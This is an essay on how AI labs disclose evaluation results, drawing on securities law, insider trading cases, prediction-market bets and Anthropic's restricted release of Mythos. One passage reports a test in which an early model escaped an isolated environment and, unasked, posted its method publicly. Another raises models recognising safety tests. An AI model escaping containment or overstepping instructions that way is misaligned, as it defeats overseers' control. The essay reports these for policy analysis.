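Much less is public about what labs show investors. Private companies often give investors confidential information when they raise money, and Regulation FD does not prevent a private lab from including test results. An investor may also get early information as an early user of a model. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested or agreed to invest in Anthropic before they became early users of Mythos.

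### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. The model proved extremely good at finding and exploiting previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public and instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable.

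Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, names eleven outside launch partners. Nine were technology companies: Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access to the model, Mythos. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks. According to Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026), Anthropic had also been talking to American officials, and Axios reported that the company had privately warned them that Mythos made large cyberattacks more likely that year.

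The terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay. Partners were to tell each other what they learned, as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

The public learned some things immediately and others only later:

| Information or access | Who had it first | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
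| How well Mythos finds and exploits flaws | Staff, outside testers, some partners and American officials | Test results and a long system card on 7 April |
| Details of particular flaws | The people who maintain the affected software | Patched examples on 7 April, with other details to follow after a fix |
| What partners found in their own software | The partners and Anthropic | Mostly totals, on 22 May |
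| Use of a Mythos-class model | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more from June | Claude Fable 5, in June |

The system card did include alarming results. In one test, researchers told an early version of the model to try to escape from an isolated computing environment and contact them. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, it succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

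For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly work out the document from the code, but when Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can check that it produces the same code. A lab can use this method to show that it had a particular finding on a particular date without helping attackers.

Anthropic had good reason to give defenders a head start, but it was too short for many of them. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, according to its progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) describes as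 part of the same Mythos class.

Anthropic had said it would need much stronger safeguards before a public release, and the later Fable 5.1 blocks some work that Mythos 5.1 allows. Defenders with unpatched software were therefore relying on those safeguards. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings. This understates progress, because the findings include minor and unconfirmed flaws and maintainers may fix a flaw without announcing it, but most of the work almost certainly remained.

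The confidentiality terms also caused trouble, because companies outside the programme needed to be warned of some findings from the start. Partners had asked for the terms because they feared becoming targets for attackers. Babu (2026) reports in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* that in May, about five weeks after the launch, Anthropic began telling partners they could generally share findings with other companies, regulators, journalists and the public, subject to the usual precautions for unpatched flaws.

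Anthropic chose the first recipients, and most of the named ones were large technology companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that power, water and healthcare were not well represented until the June expansion. Early access also gave partners a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could study the model before many of their competitors, at a time when investors already feared that such models would reduce demand for security products. A lab can use advantages like this to reward its friends, which is one of the things the SEC wanted to stop companies from doing.

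### When equal access does harm

Equal access makes sense for information used mainly for trading. If a fund manager learns a day early that a lab's flagship model has failed, the manager profits largely at the expense of whoever is on the other side of the trade, and the public gains almost nothing. A lab should therefore announce most disappointing results to everyone at once, sharing them earlier only with the lawyers, auditors and testers who need them to do their jobs.

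A software flaw is different because defenders need time to act. Suppose writing and installing a fix takes 45 days, and attackers need 5 days to turn a published flaw into an attack. If a lab publishes the details immediately, users are exposed for 40 days. If it tells the software's maintainer 40 days before it tells the public, users can avoid that exposure unless an attacker finds the flaw independently or someone leaks it.

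The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each has a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking the details before publication, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with 50 recipients and 33 per cent with 200. A longer list protects more systems directly, but the added risk is a good reason to send the details of a flaw only to the people who can fix it.

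Some results are useful to both traders and attackers. News of Mythos's abilities could move share prices, while details of the flaws it found could help attackers. A lab can announce the abilities to everyone at once and withhold the details. Anthropic more or less did this on 7 April, although some partners had known about the abilities for weeks. Even if Anthropic had been a listed company, Regulation FD would have allowed it to tell those partners early, provided that they had agreed to keep the information confidential.

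### Conditions for telling some people first

A rule for AI could keep the structure of Regulation FD, in which disclosure to everyone is the default and private disclosure needs a recognised reason. A regulator should approve a closed list of early recipients before the lab knows the result, so that the lab can't add a favoured investor or drop a critical tester afterwards. The list could name types of organisation, such as maintainers of affected software, because nobody knows in advance which program will turn out to be vulnerable.

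*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sensibly suggests that government recipients should be independent and able to protect, understand and act on the information they receive. It also suggests that developers should receive other developers' safety information only if they contribute their own. This condition gives developers a reason to take part, but it should not apply to urgent warnings, because an uncooperative developer's customers need protection too.

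Recipients should agree in writing to keep the information confidential, as they do under Regulation FD. The agreement should let them warn anyone in immediate danger and speak freely to regulators, which would have avoided the problem with the early Glasswing terms. It should also explicitly ban trading on the information, because a promise of confidentiality does not clearly rule that out.

A ban on other kinds of gain is harder to write. A security company that uses a dangerous model to improve its product profits from early access, but it also protects its customers, which is the purpose of the programme. The agreement could reasonably allow this while forbidding the company to advertise its early knowledge or use it to train a competing model.

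Finally, the lab should have to set a publication date when it first shares the result. The software industry's usual limit is 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. The lab could disclose much earlier that a model has a dangerous ability, since people can prepare for it without knowing the details. Some details, such as a method of getting a model to help build a biological weapon, should stay secret indefinitely because no patch can remove the danger.

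If news of the ability leaks before the planned date, the lab should have to confirm the main facts within about a day, much as Regulation FD requires of a company after an accidental disclosure. If details of an unpatched flaw leak, the lab should immediately tell the people affected how to protect themselves, but it should not publish the rest just to give everyone equal access.

A lab that wants more time before publishing a result should have to ask a regulator, because it may be tempted to call an embarrassing result dangerous and keep delaying. Publishing hashes of the documents can't prevent this. A hash shows that a document existed on a certain date, but the public can't tell from it whether the document describes a serious flaw or a trivial one, or whether the lab left out its worst finding. The regulator would need to see the documents themselves.

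## Insider trading on unpublished evaluation results

A lab may have good reasons to keep a test result secret for weeks, while its staff know something investors do not. Insider trading law usually lets the company keep the secret but bars the people who know it from trading on it. American courts developed most of this law from Rule 10b-5's ban on fraud, and one of the cases that shaped it was about an unpublished test.

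### A drill hole in Ontario

In November 1963, the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a hole near Timmins, Ontario. Its chief geologist examined the rock core and estimated that almost 600 feet of it averaged 1.15 per cent copper and 8.64 per cent zinc. According to the Second Circuit's *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1968), none of the company's experts had ever heard of a comparable first hole in this kind of deposit.

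The company wanted to buy the surrounding land before others learned what was under it, so its president told the exploration team to keep the result from everyone else, including other directors. The company also hid the hole and drilled a barren one nearby. During this time, several insiders and people they had tipped off bought shares and calls (options to buy shares at a fixed price). Their combined holdings rose from 1,135 shares and no calls to 8,235 shares and calls on 12,300 more.

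| Date | Event | Closing share price |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 1963 | Drilling begins | $17.38 |
| 15 November | The first hole is complete | $18.00 |
| 13 December | Chemical analysis has confirmed the estimate | $20.88 |
| 10 April 1964 | Several more holes have found ore | $30.13 |
| 15 April | The company has publicly played down rumours of a discovery | $29.38 |
| 16 April | The company announces at least 25 million tons of ore | $36.38 |
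| 15 May | A month after the announcement | $58.25 |

The trial judge thought the first drill hole was immaterial because a single core cannot prove that there is a mine. The Second Circuit disagreed. It weighed the probability of a mine against its likely size, the method the Supreme Court later adopted in *Basic*, and it treated the insiders' own purchases as strong evidence that the result mattered. Some of them had never bought the company's shares or call options before. Similarly, a lab researcher who sells shares after seeing one checkpoint's score will struggle to argue that a single score is immaterial.

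The court held that anyone with material inside information must either disclose it to the public or abstain from trading, even if the company has forbidden disclosure. The company itself had done nothing wrong by keeping the discovery secret while it bought land, because the timing of an announcement was a matter for its managers' business judgment.

Insiders must also wait to trade until the news has reached investors. One director acted too soon by ordering 2,000 shares after the press conference on 16 April but before the story appeared on the Dow Jones ticker. The court added that insiders may have to wait longer when investors need time to work out what the news means. A longer wait suits system cards, which can run to hundreds of pages. Once investors have had that time, a researcher may profit from understanding the results better than they do, because the rule requires only equal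 access to the facts.

### Who has to abstain

*Texas Gulf Sulphur* was the leading insider trading decision for about a decade, according to the SEC Historical Society. It seemed to cover anyone who had inside information, however they got it. The Supreme Court narrowed the rule in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). Vincent Chiarella worked for a printer that produced takeover documents with the companies' names left out. He worked out which companies were the targets, bought their shares and made about $30,000. The Court overturned his conviction because he owed no duty to the people who sold him the shares. Under *Chiarella*, a person has to disclose the information or abstain from trading only if a relationship of trust creates that duty, as it does between a company's insiders and its shareholders.

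*Dirks v. SEC* (1983) dealt with people who receive tips. A former officer of Equity Funding, an insurance company, told the analyst Raymond Dirks that the company had invented many of its assets. Dirks investigated and told his clients, who sold more than $16 million of Equity Funding securities before the public found out. The Supreme Court held that someone who trades on a tip is liable only if the insider breached a duty by giving it for personal benefit, and the recipient knew or should have known this. The former officer wanted to expose a fraud, so Dirks had not broken the law. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), the Court confirmed that giving a tip to a relative who trades on it counts as a personal benefit, even if the insider receives no money.

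*Dirks* is helpful for AI because it protects a lab employee from an insider trading charge if they reveal a dangerous result for the public's sake. The employee could still face consequences for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The decision also let Dirks's clients sell to people who knew nothing of the fraud, so it is better for a whistleblower to tell a regulator or the public than to tell an analyst.

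In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Court extended liability to people who misuse someone else's information. James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm advising a company that planned to bid for Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but he had deceived his firm and its client by secretly trading on their information. This misappropriation theory covers an outside evaluator who promises a lab confidentiality and then trades on its test results.

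Misappropriation requires deceiving the source of the information, which leaves a large gap. A lab that bets against cybersecurity companies the day before it announces a powerful hacking model deceives no source, because the information is its own. It could perhaps even permit its staff to make the same bet. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is better here because it applies to anyone who knows, or ought to know, that they have inside information, and it covers information that relates to a company only indirectly.

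### The Mythos leak

An AI evaluation can matter to investors in companies that own no part of the lab. In March 2026 an unsecured data store exposed details of Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model, including claims of large performance gains, and cybersecurity shares fell on 27 March. By mid-afternoon in London, CrowdStrike was down 5.4 per cent, Palo Alto Networks 5.5 per cent, Zscaler 5.6 per cent and Tenable 8.3 per cent (ShareCompare, 2026). *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) gives similar figures and also reports a 6 per cent fall in Okta.

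One day's fall does not show how much of it the leak caused. The S&P 500 also fell by about 1 per cent, according to ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak*. The bank Berenberg doubted that the abilities described were new in principle. XTB's *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026) also attributed the sell-off to Claude Code Security, an Anthropic tool that looks for vulnerabilities in software.

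The case for a real effect is that cybersecurity shares fell more than once. They had already fallen earlier in the year when Anthropic launched Claude Code Security. Palo Alto and Zscaler lost more than 10 per cent each, although Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare* notes that Palo Alto had also published weak results that week. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reports that the shares fell again in April when Anthropic announced Mythos, even though CrowdStrike and Palo Alto were among the companies selected for early access.

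Even so, an insider could have guessed the wrong direction. Analysts at Stephens, an investment bank, argued after the leak that models like Mythos might help these companies by increasing cyber threats rather than reducing the need for security products. But by late March, insiders had a strong hint from the earlier fall. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February, so they had about a month to trade before the leak, though this isn't evidence that any of them did.

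### Shadow trading

Shadow trading is using inside information from one company to trade the shares of another. In *SEC v. Panuwat*, the SEC tested whether this is illegal. Matthew Panuwat was an executive at Medivation, which made a cancer drug. In August 2016 he learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation, and within minutes he bought call options on Incyte, another mid-sized cancer drug company. When the purchase became public, Incyte's shares rose about 8 per cent because investors saw Incyte as a possible next target. Panuwat made about $107,000.

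Panuwat had no information from Incyte, so the SEC argued that he had misappropriated Medivation's. In 2022 the trial judge refused to dismiss the case, finding that information can be material to more than one company and that the statute bans fraud involving "any security", according to the law firm Carlton Fields. A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024. That September the judge fined him three times his profits and permanently barred him from serving as an officer or director of a public company, according to *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty* (Baker and Erroll, 2024). The fine was about $321,000.

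The appeal depends largely on Medivation's trading policy, which barred employees with inside information from trading in the securities of "another publicly traded company", including significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argues that the list is complete and that Incyte fell into none of its categories, because Medivation and Incyte made different drugs for different cancers. The trial judge read the list as a set of examples.

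Three Ninth Circuit judges heard the appeal on 11 June 2026. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that one judge thought the policy clearly favoured Panuwat and called the SEC's argument "very fuzzy". Another doubted several of Panuwat's points and suggested that the policy's broad wording was deliberate. Akin Gump expects Panuwat to win a new trial at most. No ruling had appeared by early December. If the verdict stands, the Ninth Circuit will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*.

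The theory fits AI labs at least as well as it fits drug companies. Incyte's shares rose because investors guessed that another buyer might appear, whereas a model that finds software flaws could directly affect what customers pay a security company. The table applies the law to invented trades, assuming that the unpublished result is material.

| Who trades | What they do | Is it illegal under Rule 10b-5? |
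|---|---|---|
| A lab researcher | Sells the lab's shares after seeing its flagship model fail | Yes |
| The researcher's brother | Sells after the researcher tips him off as a favour | Yes, for both of them |
| A lab researcher | Bets against security companies before the lab announces a hacking model | Probably, if the *Panuwat* verdict stands |
| An outside evaluator bound to confidentiality | Makes the same bet | Probably, because the evaluator deceives the lab |
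| A stranger who finds the results in an unsecured data store | Makes the same bet | Probably not |
| The lab itself | Makes the same bet | Probably not |

### Bets on model releases

Staff can also trade on what they know without buying shares. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi let people bet on events, including when an AI model will be released and which company will top a public leaderboard. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information in such markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not name the employee or describe the bets.

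The same report covers an analysis in which Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts on OpenAI-related events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. In December 2025, four accounts made more than $13,000 between them by betting that OpenAI would release a model by the 13th, as The Information reported. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th.

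The group of 13 new accounts is hard to explain by luck, but it does not prove insider trading. Outsiders sometimes predict a launch from public clues, and anyone who searches thousands of accounts will find some new ones that won by luck. The sums are also small compared with a lab's payroll. The greater danger is that a bet gives someone a stake in the lab's decision. For example, a tester who has bet that a model will be released by Friday has a reason to play down an alarming result found before then.

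The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, has an anti-fraud rule modelled on Rule 10b-5, and it warned in a 2026 advisory that the rule covers prediction markets. That spring, prosecutors and the CFTC brought the first cases. They accused an American soldier who had helped plan the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, of betting on it. In May they charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), Spagnuolo staked about $2.75 million on markets related to Google's confidential data and made about $1.2 million. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) explains that he bet on which celebrities would top Google's annual search rankings. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider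 Trading Charge* (2026) describes his case as the first prediction-market insider trading charge against an employee of a public company.

Neither case has settled the law. In September, Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that he was just gambling, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). The soldier's trial is due in December 2026. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the trial will have to address whether his bet was a "swap", a type of derivative that the CFTC regulates. Swaps include contracts on events with potential economic consequences. A bet on a major model's release seems to fit this definition better than a bet on celebrity rankings. Prosecutors have also charged Spagnuolo with wire fraud, which does not require a swap.

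Prediction markets can punish insiders faster than a court can. Kalshi caught a video editor who had bet about $4,000, with near-perfect success, on the YouTube videos of his employer, MrBeast. It suspended him for two years and fined him $20,000, and his employer fired him (Fortune, 2026). Outside evaluators should expect similar scrutiny, since a KPMG employee reportedly faces charges over bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, 2026).

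### Staff who sell their own shares

For most lab staff, selling their own shares is a much bigger temptation than betting on a prediction market. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a $500 billion valuation. If an unpublished result had made the shares worth 10 per cent less than the sale price, the buyers would have overpaid by $660 million.

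Staff at a private lab must also disclose an unpublished result or abstain from trading. The lab can solve this by showing buyers the result in confidence before they agree to a price. Buyers sometimes sign a letter accepting that the seller may know more than they do, which makes it harder for them to sue but does not bind the SEC.

The company itself can trade on undisclosed information. In 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a private skin-care company, for buying shares from its employees at low prices without telling them that outsiders had valued the company much more highly. A lab could harm its employees in the same way by buying back their shares after a large, undisclosed gain in a model's ability, especially employees who do not work on models and have not seen the evaluation scores.

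Grants of shares and options create a similar problem. Texas Gulf Sulphur's president and executive vice-president accepted share options from a board that did not know the results of the first drill hole, which were still secret. The court held that they had broken the law by not telling the directors. AI executives should make sure that whoever sets their pay has seen the latest evaluation results.

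The duty to disclose or abstain puts more pressure on labs than on companies that rarely sell shares, because labs raise money so often. A lab that needs billions of dollars for computing power cannot easily go a year without selling shares. But a private lab can meet the duty by telling only the investors who are buying, so the public may still learn nothing.

### The case for letting insiders trade

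Henry Manne, a law professor, defended insider trading in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966). He argued that insiders' trades push the share price towards its true value before the company discloses anything, so outsiders trade at more accurate prices. He also thought trading profits were a good way to reward people who create value inside large companies. Prediction platforms have revived the first argument. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that the platforms have courted people with inside information and call their bets a "signal".

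The argument about prices is partly right. Buying on good news tends to raise the price, but publication does so much more effectively. Texas Gulf Sulphur's shares rose by $12.75 during five months of secret drilling and insider buying, and by another $28 over the next five weeks. Some of the first rise probably came from rumours and unrelated good news.

A share price also carries very little information about safety. If a lab's share price drops because testers are selling, a hospital cannot tell whether the next model is a commercial failure or can break into the hospital's computers, and it would need to know about the security threat to protect itself. A market on a specific question, such as whether a lab will report a serious incident this month, would be more informative. But it would give insiders a financial reason to keep an incident secret until they had placed their bets, and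 some might be able to cause one.

Manne's argument about pay has similar problems. The Second Circuit rejected it in *Texas Gulf Sulphur*, calling such profits "forms of secret corporate compensation" taken from uninformed investors. Insiders can also profit from bad news by betting against the company, so trading would reward a team that built a faulty safeguard as well as one that built a good one. Some evidence suggests that insider trading also does wider harm. In *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002), Bhattacharya and Daouk compared countries that have stock markets and found that the cost of raising money fell after a country first prosecuted someone for insider trading, but not after it only passed a law. Countries that start prosecuting may be improving their markets in other ways at the same time, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

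### Trading limits that labs could adopt now

Labs can restrict trading without a new law. Akin Gump's *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets* advises both private and listed companies to review their rules. A lab's policy should forbid anyone with unpublished results from trading the securities of any company those results could affect, or betting on related events. It should say "any company" explicitly, to avoid a dispute like the one over Medivation's list. The same terms should apply to outside evaluators. They should also bind the lab itself, because American law probably leaves it free to trade on its own secrets.

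Companies usually ban staff from trading company shares for a few weeks around each earnings report. These blackout periods don't suit evaluations, because results can come on any day. A lab's blackout should instead start when an important test begins, because testers may be able to predict the result, and end a day or two after publication. Staff who run such tests constantly might then never be free to sell. They could use a trading plan that the SEC already recognises, in which an employee schedules future sales while having no inside information. Ordinary employees must wait 30 days after adopting the plan before the first sale.

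European companies must also keep insider lists, which record who has each piece of inside information and when they got it. A lab could generate most of such a list automatically from its computer logs, but the list is useful only if access is limited. Google said that Spagnuolo had used "a tool available to all employees", according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). Limiting access reduces safety, however, because fewer people will be able to notice that a result is alarming or that managers have ignored it. Where preventing insider trading conflicts with safety, a lab should let more of its staff see safety results and restrict their trading, rather than hide the results so that staff can trade freely.

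These measures would remove one reason to delay or distort a result and make evaluators easier to trust, but they would not make labs disclose any results. The Texas Gulf Sulphur insiders could have complied with the law by not trading and saying nothing. Similarly, a lab whose staff never trade can keep an alarming result secret indefinitely.

### Disclose or do not deploy

An AI rule could apply the same choice to deployment, so that a lab with an alarming result would have to either disclose it to a regulator or not deploy the model. Deployment, the act that creates the danger, would trigger the duty to disclose, much as trading does for an insider. A lab could still keep a failed experiment to itself as long as it did not use the model.

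The analogy with insider trading is limited. Once an insider discloses bad news, buyers can protect themselves by offering less or walking away. If a lab announces that its model can help build a biological weapon and then releases the model, the potential victims have no such choice. The lab should therefore report the result and wait for a fixed period before deployment, so that the regulator has time to demand stronger safeguards or block the release.

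"Deploy" would have to include internal deployment, which the state AI laws leave out of their definition. Otherwise a lab could use a dangerous model for months to write the lab's code and train the model's successor. Testing and repairing the model would have to remain lawful, or the lab could not fix the problems it had found. Some uses fall between deployment and testing and are harder to classify, such as having the model help evaluate its own safeguards. A workable rule might be to count a use as deployment if the model can change anything outside an isolated test environment.

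Some results should be reported even if the lab shelves the model. Someone could steal it, or a rival could be a few months from the same ability. A model that has broken into an outside system has also already done harm. A lab that shelves a model should therefore be exempt only from reporting dangers that stay inside the lab.

A lab could also avoid the choice by not running the test, so the rule should require a minimum set of tests before deployment. The full rule would be "test, then disclose or do not deploy". An insider can stop trading with almost no harm, but if an alarming result appears after release, switching off a model that hospitals and banks rely on could itself do harm. The lab should have to report such a result quickly, and the regulator should decide whether the model stays in use.

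The SEC would be a poor choice to enforce this. It has few people who can judge a biological or cyber evaluation, and its task is to protect investors, who may be pleased with the model. California's attorney general can already seek penalties under SB 53, but the maximum of $1 million per violation is too low. A lab earning $10 million a day from a model would make that in less than three hours. Panuwat's fine, which was three times his profits, is a better example to follow. But a multiple of profits would do little to a lab that loses money, so the penalty should depend on revenue.

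The closest existing enforcer is the European Commission's AI Office, since the AI Act allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that poses a serious systemic risk. But its powers mainly cover models on the European market and might not extend to one that a Californian lab used only in-house. In the United States, Congress could give a specialist federal agency the power to receive results and stop a deployment. A state could do something similar by letting its attorney general ask a court for an urgent order, with technical advice from the office that receives the reports.

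These enforcers would find concealed deployments harder to detect than insider trades. Exchanges and brokers keep their own records of every trade, and even Polymarket's bets leave a public record. But a lab that uses a model internally holds most of the evidence itself. A regulator would need the right to inspect the lab's access logs, and could check them against the records of the cloud companies from which many labs rent computing power.

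## Periodic reports

An insider can satisfy the duty to disclose or abstain by staying silent and not trading, and a lab could similarly satisfy a rule of "disclose or do not deploy" by staying silent and not deploying. Listed companies cannot avoid periodic reports this way. They must report on scheduled dates, even if they have sold no shares and made no announcements, and even if the news is bad.

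### How Forms 10-K and 10-Q work

The largest companies must file Form 10-K within 60 days of the end of their financial year, and the smallest have 90 days. Companies must also file Form 10-Q within 40 or 45 days of the end of each of the first three quarters. A company that misses a deadline must file a notice by the next business day explaining why, which gives it 15 more days for an annual report or 5 for a quarterly one. Because everyone knows when a report is due, a company can't hide bad news by staying silent as if it had nothing to report, as firms can in Dye's theory.

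Fixed reporting dates are useful because managers seem to delay bad news when they can. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (2009), Kothari, Shu and Wysocki found that share prices react more strongly to bad announcements than to good ones. They inferred that managers release good news gradually but let bad news accumulate before disclosing it.

The forms also specify which subjects a company must address. Form 10-K has numbered items for the business, its risks, cybersecurity, lawsuits, management's discussion of the results, the financial statements and, since Dodd-Frank, mine safety. A company must keep the heading of every item and say so if it has nothing to report. This requirement matters more after *Macquarie*, because investors cannot sue for fraud over a pure omission, but a false "none" is a misstatement. Form 10-Q is looser and lets a company skip most of the non-financial items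 when they have not changed.

Finally, the figures are comparable from year to year. A company shows this year's sales beside last year's, under the same accounting rules, and if it changes its accounting method, it usually has to recalculate the earlier figures. A company with falling sales may add a more flattering measure, but it can't drop the old one.

### Known trends

Past results may not show a problem that managers already expect, so Item 303 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires management to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the business. Managers can leave out a trend or event if they conclude that it is not reasonably likely to continue or happen. If they can't tell, they must assume that it will, and disclose it unless a material effect is not reasonably likely.

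In 1992 the SEC found that Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, had broken the rule on known trends even though its accounts were accurate. Caterpillar's Brazilian subsidiary brought in about 5 per cent of the company's revenue in 1989 but 23 per cent of its profit. In early 1990 managers told the board that Brazil's economic policies could badly hurt the coming year's results. The annual report combined Brazil's results with those of the rest of the business, so investors could not see how much of the profit came from Brazil. Caterpillar settled without admitting or denying the findings.

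AI labs have no equivalent duty to discuss known trends, which may be the part of periodic reporting most useful to them. Suppose a lab's last three models recognised that they were being tested in 10, 30 and 60 per cent of safety evaluations. The lab could report each figure honestly in that model's system card and call it acceptable. A duty to discuss known trends would make the lab present the three figures together and explain how a rise to 90 per cent would affect its safety tests. The default for uncertain cases also suits alarming results, since managers who cannot rule out a danger would have to discuss it.

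### Who has to file

A company starts filing these reports when it lists its shares on an exchange or sells shares to the public in a registered offering. Anthropic did both in November 2026, and its first annual report is due around the end of March 2027.

Congress added another route into periodic reporting in 1964, because some large companies had thousands of shareholders but no listing. Section 12(g) of the Exchange Act now applies to a company with more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares held by either 2,000 people or 500 people who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors are, broadly, people the law assumes are rich enough to look after themselves. Until the JOBS Act of 2012, 500 holders of any kind were enough. Google passed that number in 2003 and filed for its public offering in April 2004, on the deadline for it to start reporting anyway.

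The 2012 Act raised the shareholder limit and stopped counting employees who received their shares as pay. Those employees were the reason many technology companies had reached 500. The count also covers only holders of record, meaning the names on the company's books, so a fund that pools money from 300 investors normally counts as one. A lab can therefore raise tens of billions of dollars from a few hundred funds, give shares to thousands of staff, and stay below the limit.

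Counting shareholders is a sensible way to decide whether investors need protection, but it doesn't show how dangerous a model is. The computing power and revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are much better for judging that. They also apply equally to private and listed labs, so a lab can't avoid them by staying private.

### The proposal to report twice a year

The SEC required half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970. On 5 May 2026 it proposed to let companies choose between the two. According to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*, a company could replace its three 10-Qs with one report on a new Form 10-S, covering the first six months of its year. The new form would have the same contents as a 10-Q and the same 40- or 45-day deadline. A company would choose each year by ticking a box on its 10-K. It could still publish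 first- and third-quarter earnings. If it went back to quarterly reports, it would have to produce the previous year's missing quarters for comparison.

The SEC's chairman presents the change as a way to get more companies to list. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (Atkins, 2026), he says the present rules are too rigid and that companies and their investors should decide how often to report. FCLTGlobal, which promotes long-term investing, argues that the quarterly cycle distorts managers' decisions, attracts short-term investors and makes listing less attractive, because private companies are exempt. Rice Business quotes a letter from academics who support the proposal. They argue that companies differ in size, industry and complexity, so the best reporting frequency probably differs too.

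Most investor groups disagree. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) calls quarterly reports a "reality check" on share prices and doubts that Form 10-Q keeps many companies from listing. The SEC's own Investor Advisory Committee opposed the plan in June (The D&O Diary, 2026). Advisers' groups and the CFA Institute warned that the plan would widen information gaps and raise costs (Almazora, 2026). The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents the fund industry, suggests a compromise that keeps the quarterly accounts and management's discussion but trims the rest of the form.

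The evidence on short-term thinking is mixed. AFREF, a campaign group that opposes the change, cites a study of British companies that found that moving from quarterly to half-yearly reports "is not an effective remedy" for it. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) found that American companies invested less after they began to report more often in the decades before 1970. That finding is a reason to take the complaint seriously, though evidence from the 1950s and 1960s may not apply well to companies today. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (CCMR, 2026) reviewed the research and found the potential benefits unclear.

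The campaign group Keep It Quarterly says in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) that the SEC received more than 200,000 comments on its proposal for semiannual reporting, 99 per cent of them opposed. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* page confirms only that it received a large number. The rule was still a proposal on 24 November 2026, when a group of Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the rule's benefits and understated its harms.

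For AI evaluations, the weakest argument is that each company should choose how often it reports. Managers may well know best what a report costs their shareholders and what it is worth to them. But they don't have the same reason to consider outsiders whom a model could harm, and the labs with the worst results would gain the most from a longer gap between reports.

### What AI developers report regularly

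Several AI rules already require recurring reports. The table compares them with each other, leaving aside the reports that follow an incident.

| Report | How often | Contents | Reader | What may stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the lab sets | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Whatever the lab does not put in its summary, since the law lists no items |
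| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Much the same | A state office, in confidence | Much the same, but the summary must not mislead |
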